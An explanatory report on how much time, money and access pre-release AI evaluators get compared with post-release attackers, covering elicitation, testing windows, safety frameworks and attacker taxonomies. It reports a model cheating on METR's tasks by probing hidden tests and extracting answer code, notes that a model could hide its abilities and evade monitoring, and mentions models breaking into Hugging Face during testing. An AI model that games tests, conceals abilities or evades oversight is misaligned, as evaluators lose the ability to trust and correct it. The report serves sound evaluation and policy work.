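# Resource differences between pre-release AI evaluators and post-release attackers

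## What does it mean to say attackers have more resources than evaluators?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and often outside testers check whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. The people who run these tests, the evaluators, have a budget and an evaluation window, the period between their first access to the model and the release decision. Attackers, or "threat actors", get the model after release, and some of them can work with it for months. So attackers may get something dangerous out of a model even if the evaluators could not.

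A company whose new model writes good code might fear that a criminal with ordinary computing skills could use it to break into a hospital's network and hold the hospital's files to ransom. This is a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. A threat model usually includes a bottleneck, a step the attacker must complete that is hard enough to stop most attempts. In this example, the bottleneck could be exploiting a flaw in the hospital's software. The evaluators can't attack a real hospital, so they build a practice network with similar flaws and test whether the model can break in.

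How well a model does in a test depends a lot on how the testers run it. A model that gives a useless answer to a bare question may succeed with a command line, a better prompt and a hundred attempts. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists the usual techniques: prompts that break a task into parts, tools such as internet access, picking the best of many answers, and "scaffolds", which are programs that lead a model through a task step by step. The paper cites research in which such techniques helped as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Under-elicitation means getting less out of a model than more effort or skill would have.

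The evaluators might also run an uplift study, which measures how much more people can do with the model than with other tools, such as internet search. The study compares people who have the model with people who don't. In the hospital case, the company could give twenty computing students the model and twenty others a search engine, then count how many in each group get into the practice network.

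Developers use the results in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous ability (capability thresholds) to the safeguards each level requires, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The thresholds often describe the attacker as well as the model. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one threshold for help to people with basic technical backgrounds and another for help to a well-resourced team (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). A rule-out is a finding, strong enough to act on, that a model is below a threshold.

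### The inability argument

A company that releases a model because it is below a threshold is making what safety researchers call an inability argument: the model is acceptably safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. With the steps written out, it runs like this:

1. The evaluators have identified every route by which an attacker could use the model to cause the harm.
2. An attacker who can't get the model through the test tasks can't cause the harm with it.
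3. The evaluators tried hard to get the model through the test tasks, and it failed.
4. No attacker will get more out of the model than the evaluators did.
5. Therefore no attacker will cause the harm with this model's help.

Companies rarely state all of this explicitly. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the standard workflow: list the ways the model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks, try to get the model to do them, and act if it can. The paper points out that this workflow moves from "the evaluators couldn't make it work" to "the model is safe to deploy" without stating the inference, and it recommends that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind it. Each assumption can fail separately. For example, the criminal might ignore the software flaw and have the model write a convincing email to a nurse, in which case the practice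 network was the wrong test, however well the evaluators ran it.

Resources matter to the claim that attackers will get no further than evaluators. Let $c(e)$ be the best result anyone can get from the model with effort $e$, and let $T$ be the level at which the model becomes dangerous. A failed test shows that $c(e_{\text{test}}) < T$, where $e_{\text{test}}$ is the evaluators' effort, but the company needs to know that $c(e_{\text{attack}}) < T$, where $e_{\text{attack}}$ is the attackers' effort. Extra effort, sensibly used, doesn't lower the best available result, so the failed test is enough whenever $e_{\text{attack}} \le e_{\text{test}}$. If attackers put in more effort than the evaluators did, the failed test alone doesn't establish whether they can reach $T$. The company then needs some further fact, such as how quickly results improve with effort, or a safety margin, which is a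 gap deliberately left between the measured result and the threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart stated the condition in words a month later in a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They wrote that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities for misuse testing to work. They thought this was feasible in principle but extremely unlikely to be true of evaluations at the time.

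Developers and regulators have since accepted some version of the condition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, required the company to show that its researchers could not elicit sufficiently useful results when "given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". If it couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its appendices (in *AI Act Documents*) commit signatories to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk.

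If evaluators only have to elicit at least as much capability from a model as attackers do, matching the attackers is enough. But elicitation depends on luck as well as effort, and a released model may face many equally skilled attackers, so matching a typical attacker doesn't guarantee matching the most successful one.

Companies don't necessarily show that they meet even the lower bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates how well developers justify that their elicitation matches that of potential attackers. One framework scored 50%. It named sensible techniques, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and letting the model use tools, but didn't connect them to what attackers would try.

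### Why success proves more than failure

If the model gets into the practice network even once, the company knows the model is capable of it. A failure shows only that the model did not get in with the prompts, tools and number of attempts it was given. Test results therefore put a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound.

An early example shows how large the error can be. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a set of computer security tests on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. When another team, Project Naptime, put the same model in a new scaffold (the software around a model), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. This dramatic jump probably shouldn't serve as a standard correction factor, since it reflects how little the original test got out of the model as well as how good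 the new scaffold was. But the choice of scaffold still matters a great deal. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's pass rates on a benchmark of 89 computer tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. An evaluator using one of the weaker scaffolds would therefore see the model succeed far less often than an attacker using one of the stronger ones.

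*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls the lower-bound point "a commonplace of AI evaluation" and adds a limit that no budget removes. If a model can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and perhaps more, it could imitate a weaker model exactly, and no test of behaviour alone would expose it. Anyone who argues from behaviour that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model isn't concealing it. Concealment is a separate problem from under-elicitation, which arises even with a model that hides nothing.

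A model's success on a test also proves only that it can do the test task. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of the questions on a security test will probably do about as well on similar questions from the same set, but real tasks aren't drawn from a set of questions. Riegler and colleagues argue that the ability may belong to the model and its surrounding software together, in which case an attacker who obtains only the model lacks part of it.

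A model's performance in pre-release tests is a poor guide to how useful or dangerous it will be after release. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem the "evaluation gap" and give three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to measure; a multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model find the right answer by a shortcut. Second, good scores don't guarantee good behaviour in use. In one study, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as before. Third, testers can't anticipate every way a model might go wrong.

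Pre-release tests can overstate or understate the risk from attackers. Bengio and colleagues observe that test scores often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, because tests leave out the complications of real tasks. They also warn that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team (testers who play the part of an adversary) finds none, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. In the hospital case, an attacker might get more help from the model than the evaluators did and still fail, because a real network has alarms and staff who could notice the attack.

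### What counts as a resource

So far "effort" has been a single number. In practice it is several things, and neither side has more of all of them.

| Resource | In the hospital case | Who usually has more |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months spent looking for a way in | Attackers, because the evaluators' window closes |
| People | Hands to try different approaches | Evaluators against a lone criminal; a state can field more |
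| Money and computing | Longer runs, more attempts, further training | Evaluators against most attackers; a state may match them |
| Domain knowledge | Knowing how hospital networks fail | Evaluators against amateurs; less clear against specialists |
| Access to the model | Versions that don't refuse, permission to retrain | Evaluators, unless the model's parameters are public or stolen |
| Freedom to act | Choice of targets and methods, no need to hide | Attackers for real targets; evaluators for working openly |

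Most of these also appear in the EU code. According to *AI Act Documents*, signatories must give their evaluation teams access to the model, information, time, computing budgets, staff and engineering support. Freedom to act differs from the other resources because no company can simply grant it. Bengio and colleagues note that testing for some dangerous abilities might mean prompting a model to do dangerous things, including parts of weapons development, and evaluators have scruples about this that attackers don't.

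Evaluators' biggest advantage is access. They may get a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The hospital criminal gets the public version and has to persuade it to help, using an account that the company can monitor and close. An extra month with the public version may be less useful than a day with the helpful-only model. This advantage mostly disappears with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Barnett and Thiergart say that attackers are then on essentially the same footing as evaluators, and the same is true of a stolen model.

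"Attackers have more resources than evaluators" is true of some attackers and some resources. The AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers by their elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and computing resources, and an attacker can be strong in one and weak in another. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, whose full abilities are secret and therefore hard to estimate. They also suggest that evaluators may not always need to assume the worst, because a state that already employs human experts may find it easier to pursue its goal directly than to spend heavily on eliciting a model that isn't much better than those experts. That changes if the model offers something new or makes an attack much cheaper to run at scale.

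### Could the model do more, or could a person do more with it?

People who complain that evaluations are too short often conflate two questions. One is whether the model would do more if someone put more effort into eliciting its capabilities. The other is whether a person would achieve more with the model if they had more time to use it.

Suppose the company tries every scaffold it can find and the model still can't get into the practice network alone. That is good evidence about the model, but much weaker evidence about what a criminal could do with it after spending six months learning which of its suggestions to distrust and picking up a fair amount about networks. The criminal and the model together become more capable, even though the model itself hasn't improved. Evaluators can also have the advantage, as when an expert team gets the model to break in using a scaffold that the criminal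 could neither build nor find.

The lower-bound argument applies only partly to the question about people, because more time also helps people who don't have the model. If $p_M(t)$ is the share of people who succeed with the model after time $t$, and $p_0(t)$ is the share who succeed without it, then uplift is $p_M(t) - p_0(t)$, and both terms can rise. If 10% of the students with the model get in after two weeks, against 5% of those with a search engine, uplift is 5 percentage points. After six months the figures might be 60% and 20%, which would raise uplift to 40 points, or 60% and 58%, which would lower it to 2. A short study can therefore underestimate how many people will eventually succeed with the model and still overestimate the uplift.

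For misuse, evaluators don't need to find everything the model could possibly do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that misuse depends on what humans can elicit, whereas an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had found. The inability argument is therefore easier to support for misuse than for autonomous systems. The hospital criminal gains nothing if evaluators miss an ability that no attacker could elicit, but evaluators still have to judge how far that criminal would get with months to practise.

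## How much time, staff and money do evaluators get before a release?

Outside testers usually get one to four weeks with a new model before its release, judging by the few cases with published dates. Most of those dates come from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work without human help. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 four weeks before releasing it in August 2025. In February of that year, METR had only a week with GPT-4.5, and it tested an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during development. More recently, METR had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and called the resulting evaluation preliminary (METR, 2026).

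Government testers sometimes get more time. The UK's AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | Earlier checkpoint and some of OpenAI's own test results |
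| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | Early checkpoints |
| GPT-5 and Agent, summer 2025 | AI Security Institute | From May 2025, in weekly rounds | Non-public tools, for testing safeguards |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, with visible reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given in METR's report | Final version, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning |
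| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | The model through an API, for five tasks |

METR mostly tested whether these models could automate AI research or, in some cases, keep themselves running without human help, rather than whether people could misuse them. It states that it did not assess misuse of GPT-5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI brought in other outside testers to assess GPT-5 on offensive hacking and on planning laboratory work, but they may not have had four weeks, as METR did.

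A company's own staff can also start much earlier, because they can test each checkpoint as training produces it. The chemical, biological and cyber evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rely heavily on the company's own tests. So the table probably understates the total time evaluators spend on a model, and it gives little information about the time they spend testing for misuse.

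Evaluators with two weeks of access can get much less than two weeks of useful testing. According to its published diary, METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Everything in the published report dates from after the bug notice, except results clearly labelled as coming from an early checkpoint.

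More computing power probably wouldn't have changed the result much. The model could use 32 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) for each attempt at a task, the most METR had allowed up to then, but it made only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's, although infrastructure problems kept METR from running both on the same tasks. An attacker who simply bought more tokens or used the standard product would therefore have gained little on tasks like these. A better scaffold could still have helped, but METR thought it was unlikely to change its conclusions.

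### Shorter windows and higher costs

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. A few months later METR had four weeks to test GPT-5, so testing periods haven't shrunk steadily.

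The complaint came up again in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and a rate limit capped how many requests it accepted in a given time. They soon hit the limit and couldn't run large tests before the release. The number of days testers get therefore overstates how much testing they can do.

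Good tests are also becoming expensive to build. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for others, for a harder version of a popular hacking test. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published, so they couldn't have read the answers during training. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that building the test responsibly meant buying information about such flaws on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test with twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. Canal also said he would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments, which are among the best-funded attackers and bid up prices. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

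Companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. Chan thinks this explains the short windows, limited access and expensive tests. The same applies to government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British testing institutes as voluntary.

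Funding for outside testing varies widely. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies provide access and tokens. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is bringing in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. That could pay for far more testing than METR can do, but it also gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet.

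Figures for staff are scarcer. METR published neither a headcount nor a total cost for its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with fairly good access but couldn't measure how capable it was. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and provided a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold.

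METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon. It has a set of software tasks and an estimate of how long each would take a skilled person. It runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and the fit determines $a$ and $b$. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so $t_{50} = e^{a/b}$. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so its estimated time horizon depends heavily on its results on a few long ones.

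GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

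| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest was well beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Counting cheating runs as successes raised the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold, a much larger effect than in November 2025. METR had then found 14 cheating runs out of 385 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes raised the estimate from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

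METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This seems reasonable when the threshold is still some way off, but the same evidence would be much weaker for a model close to it, because a modest jump above the trend could put the model over the threshold.

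METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. With more time, it could have rewritten the instructions, fixed the bugs and rerun the affected tasks, which might have filled the gaps in its data. Building longer tasks is slower, but testers can do it between releases. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were using new, harder tasks, on which public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). These better measurements came too late to inform the decisions to release those models.

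Giving evaluators more days wouldn't settle how to score an attempt in which the model cheats. Suppose a model gets into the practice hospital network from the previous section by a route the evaluators never intended. If it used a fault that exists only in the test setup, the company learns little about real hospitals. But if it found a real flaw that the evaluators had overlooked, it has shown the ability they were worried about, and an attacker wouldn't care that it had broken the rules. Someone has to review each attempt and decide what it is evidence of.

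More time with the same access would not show whether a model had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model seemed better behaved, METR would worry that it had merely learned to evade the monitoring. METR says testers cannot check this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

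METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The EU's 20 business days

In Appendix 3.4 of its Code of Practice, the European Commission gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and evaluation methods. Evaluators need that time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results.

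The appendix also recommends that evaluation teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question; a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field would indicate this. Teams should have enough computing for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. A shared connection that hits its usage cap before the tests finish would probably fall short of this.

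METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks, which roughly matches the EU's figure of 20 business days, and to Claude Opus 5.5 for half as long. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example rather than a fixed minimum, the company's own teams may have taken longer, and an outside tester who arrives with finished tasks needs less time than one who has to design them. But under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators are also supposed to get adequate time and resources, and ten business days leave little time to deal with a bug like the one that affected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

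Under the Code, a company can avoid outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

An attacker who works with a released model for six months has about 130 business days, more than six times as many as evaluators have even when they get the full 20. Whether evaluators can still match relevant attackers' elicitation, as the Code requires, depends on how much the extra months improve the attackers' results.

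### Outside auditors in the United States

American commitments have so far been more specific about who will evaluate models than about how long evaluators will have. In September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline determines how many days an auditor gets with a model or what the auditor may see.

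On 12 September, Constantin reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups could test models during training, but named no partners and set no terms for access. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that these agreements meet OpenAI's commitments under the Accord, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than "employee level" access.

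The new agreements give evaluators much more time. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks on site from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work, approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it.

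Evaluators given more time haven't always had enough access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Confidentiality can also keep the public from checking what evaluators learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk.

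These pilots mostly examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. They may provide a good deal of evidence about whether a model would deceive OpenAI, but they aren't designed to find out what a patient criminal could get from the released version.

### Testing during training

Several evaluators now argue that outside testing should begin while a model is still in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can cause harm while the company uses it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. And models can recognise that they are being tested, which makes their test behaviour less informative. Apollo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's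 models, during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A test of the final version would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

Apollo's argument is mainly about models that act against their developers, but working with early checkpoints would also give evaluators a longer head start in testing for misuse. They could debug their tests, build their scaffolds and get some feel for the model before the final version arrived, then spend a short window on the hardest questions. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. The EU's Code also calls for companies to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, without the full requirements of Appendix 3.

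Early testing has drawbacks. Later training can add abilities that a checkpoint lacked, so evaluators still have to repeat the important tests on the final version. According to the Code, deeper access can make a model harder to secure. Six people who spend four months inside one company can't test another company's models during that time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

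A legal minimum would stop companies from cutting testing time when a release is close. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new checkpoint with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything but safety testing. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90. It would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and the auditor could waive it in an emergency. Training could continue during the wait, because pausing it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Developers would still lose up to three months' use of their best model, which is a serious loss if they rely on it for their own research. At 90 days, evaluators would have about three times the EU's 20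 business days, though they would spend some of that time on checkpoints that the company never releases.

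## What resources do safety frameworks assume an attacker has?

Whether 20 business days of testing are enough depends on which attackers the evaluators are trying to match. Most safety frameworks describe an attacker's skill but not their money, team size or time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the attacker descriptions from the twelve frameworks that AI companies had published by 21 April 2026. It covers hacking and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Only Magic, which develops coding models, specified both a budget and a length of time for an attacker. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia didn't describe an attacker.

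Two companies have published newer documents since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains in use, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach. For the other five companies, the table uses the versions Zhang surveyed.

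| Company | Skill | Money | Team | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Basic technical background; for novel weapons, recent PhDs from top programmes | For novel weapons, millions of dollars | Individuals or groups; for novel weapons, a "well-resourced team" | Not given |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Novices with a basic technical background; experts | Not given | For hacking, "small organizations" | Not given |
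| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not given | "Low to medium resourced"; "well-resourced" states | Not given | Not given |
| Meta, April 2026 | Low, moderate and high | "Well-resourced"; "extensive resources" | Small cells and larger groups | None for attackers, but a month of expert teams' work is a yardstick for hacking |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | From low-skilled to PhD level | For the strongest hackers, "well-resourced" | Not given | Not given |
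| Amazon, February 2025 | Non-experts for weapons; undergraduate-level knowledge for hacking | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Magic, July 2024 | For hacking, a talented computer science undergraduate | $1 million in computing | One person | Three months |

Companies describe attackers' skill because they use it to grade models. A model must be contributing more if the attacker it helps knows less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's scale for CBRN weapons. A model is a "medium" risk if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert working on a known weapon, a "high" risk if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with a general science education, and a "critical" risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

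This is a sensible way to grade models, but it doesn't tell evaluators how much effort to put into a test. In the hospital case, the company knows that the criminal has ordinary computing skills, so it knows whom to recruit for a study. It still has to decide whether to give the participants a weekend or six months, and $100 of computing or $100,000.

Most companies don't define labels such as "well-resourced", so readers can't tell what resources the attacker is assumed to have. Anthropic is a partial exception. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 its policy referred instead to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and in May it changed this to a "well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. "Well-resourced" sounds richer than "moderately resourced",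 but the attacker no longer has to be a state, so readers need the footnote to tell how much money Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic doesn't specify how long the team has.

Anthropic is also fairly exact about what this team lacks. A model crosses the threshold if it lets the team do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Both companies specify these baseline tools more precisely than they specify how much time the attacker has. Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for hacking, so it doesn't cover the hospital criminal.

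OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* adds "small organizations" to its middle tier for hacking, without giving a size. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Smaller attacks probably need fewer people and less money, but OpenAI describes its "novice" attacker in the same words in both documents.

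The attacker's skill hardly matters at OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anyone who could give such a model a goal could use it. Money would still matter, since a richer attacker could run the model more times. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out capabilities at this level in its Astra model.

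### Magic's undergraduate with $1 million

Magic's threshold for hacking describes a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends "3 months and $1m in compute" and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could test most of this by giving suitable students the model, three months and $1 million of computing each, and counting how many break into a realistic copy of a power company's network.

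The evaluator would then run out of time. Three months is about 65 business days, more than three times the EU's example of 20 and more than six times what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. The company would have to start testing an early checkpoint during training, or run a shorter test and estimate the rest. It would also have to decide what counts as a "substantial chance", since success rates of 10% and 50% could both qualify.

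Magic probably didn't intend anyone to run this experiment. In the passage that METR quotes, Magic calls its capability levels "illustrative" and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. METR also lists seven frameworks that include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities, and the list covers every company in the table except Magic. Magic describes its attacker more exactly than the other six companies, which mostly leave theirs vague, but it made no clear commitment to try as hard as that attacker would.

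### RAND's five tiers

More exact descriptions of attackers exist in computer security. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a report in 2024 on how to stop people stealing model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. As Zhang summarises it, the report has five tiers of "operational capacity":

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who take an opportunity when they see one.
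3. Organised cybercriminals, and insiders.
4. Institutions with leading hacking abilities, on a routine operation.
5. The most capable of these institutions, on an operation that they treat as a top priority.

RAND describes its attacker tiers by headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. The second tier, for example, has enough detail to design a test around. The attacker might be one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

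Some AI companies already use RAND's scales for their original purpose, which is assessing how well model weights are protected from theft. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal its weights at the level of RAND's third tier. Anthropic uses a RAND security level to describe how well developers should guard the weights of more dangerous models.

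RAND's tiers are hard to apply to misuse. A thief's work is mostly done once the weights are stolen, but someone who misuses a model often starts with legitimate access, through an ordinary account or a download, and then has to carry out the rest of the attack. The tiers measure skill at breaking into computers, so they rank a cybercrime syndicate above a lone microbiologist even if nobody in the syndicate has worked in a laboratory. They fit the hospital case better because that attack also involves breaking into computers.

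RAND also groups resources together, so an attacker with more people generally has more money and time. Real attackers can have plenty of one resource and little of another. A lone extremist, for example, may have years to spare but almost no money.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes to describe attackers by six attributes that can vary separately. Three of them have numerical cut-offs:

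| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |
| Organisation | One person, or two to four sharing all the work | About 4 to 12, informal leader | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |

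The other three attributes are skill with AI, knowledge of the field and infrastructure. The lowest level of AI skill is writing prompts in an ordinary chat window. Higher levels include running one's own copy of a model and building automated workflows around it, and the highest include changing a model's weights and making breakthroughs. Knowledge ranges from none to mastery. Infrastructure has only four tiers, ranging from things anyone can buy or download to large permanent facilities.

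The cut-offs for money and time are rough and come from records of past attacks, mostly terrorist plots and network intrusions. Zhang calls the top tier for money preliminary because few attackers have spent that much. The time data combine how long terrorists planned with how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed, which are different parts of an attack.

Even rough tiers allow some comparisons between companies. Magic's lone undergraduate is in the fourth tier for time and on the border between the third and fourth for money. Anthropic's "well-resourced team" has millions of dollars, which probably puts it in the fourth tier for money. The student's budget is therefore close to the team's, although the labels alone don't show this.

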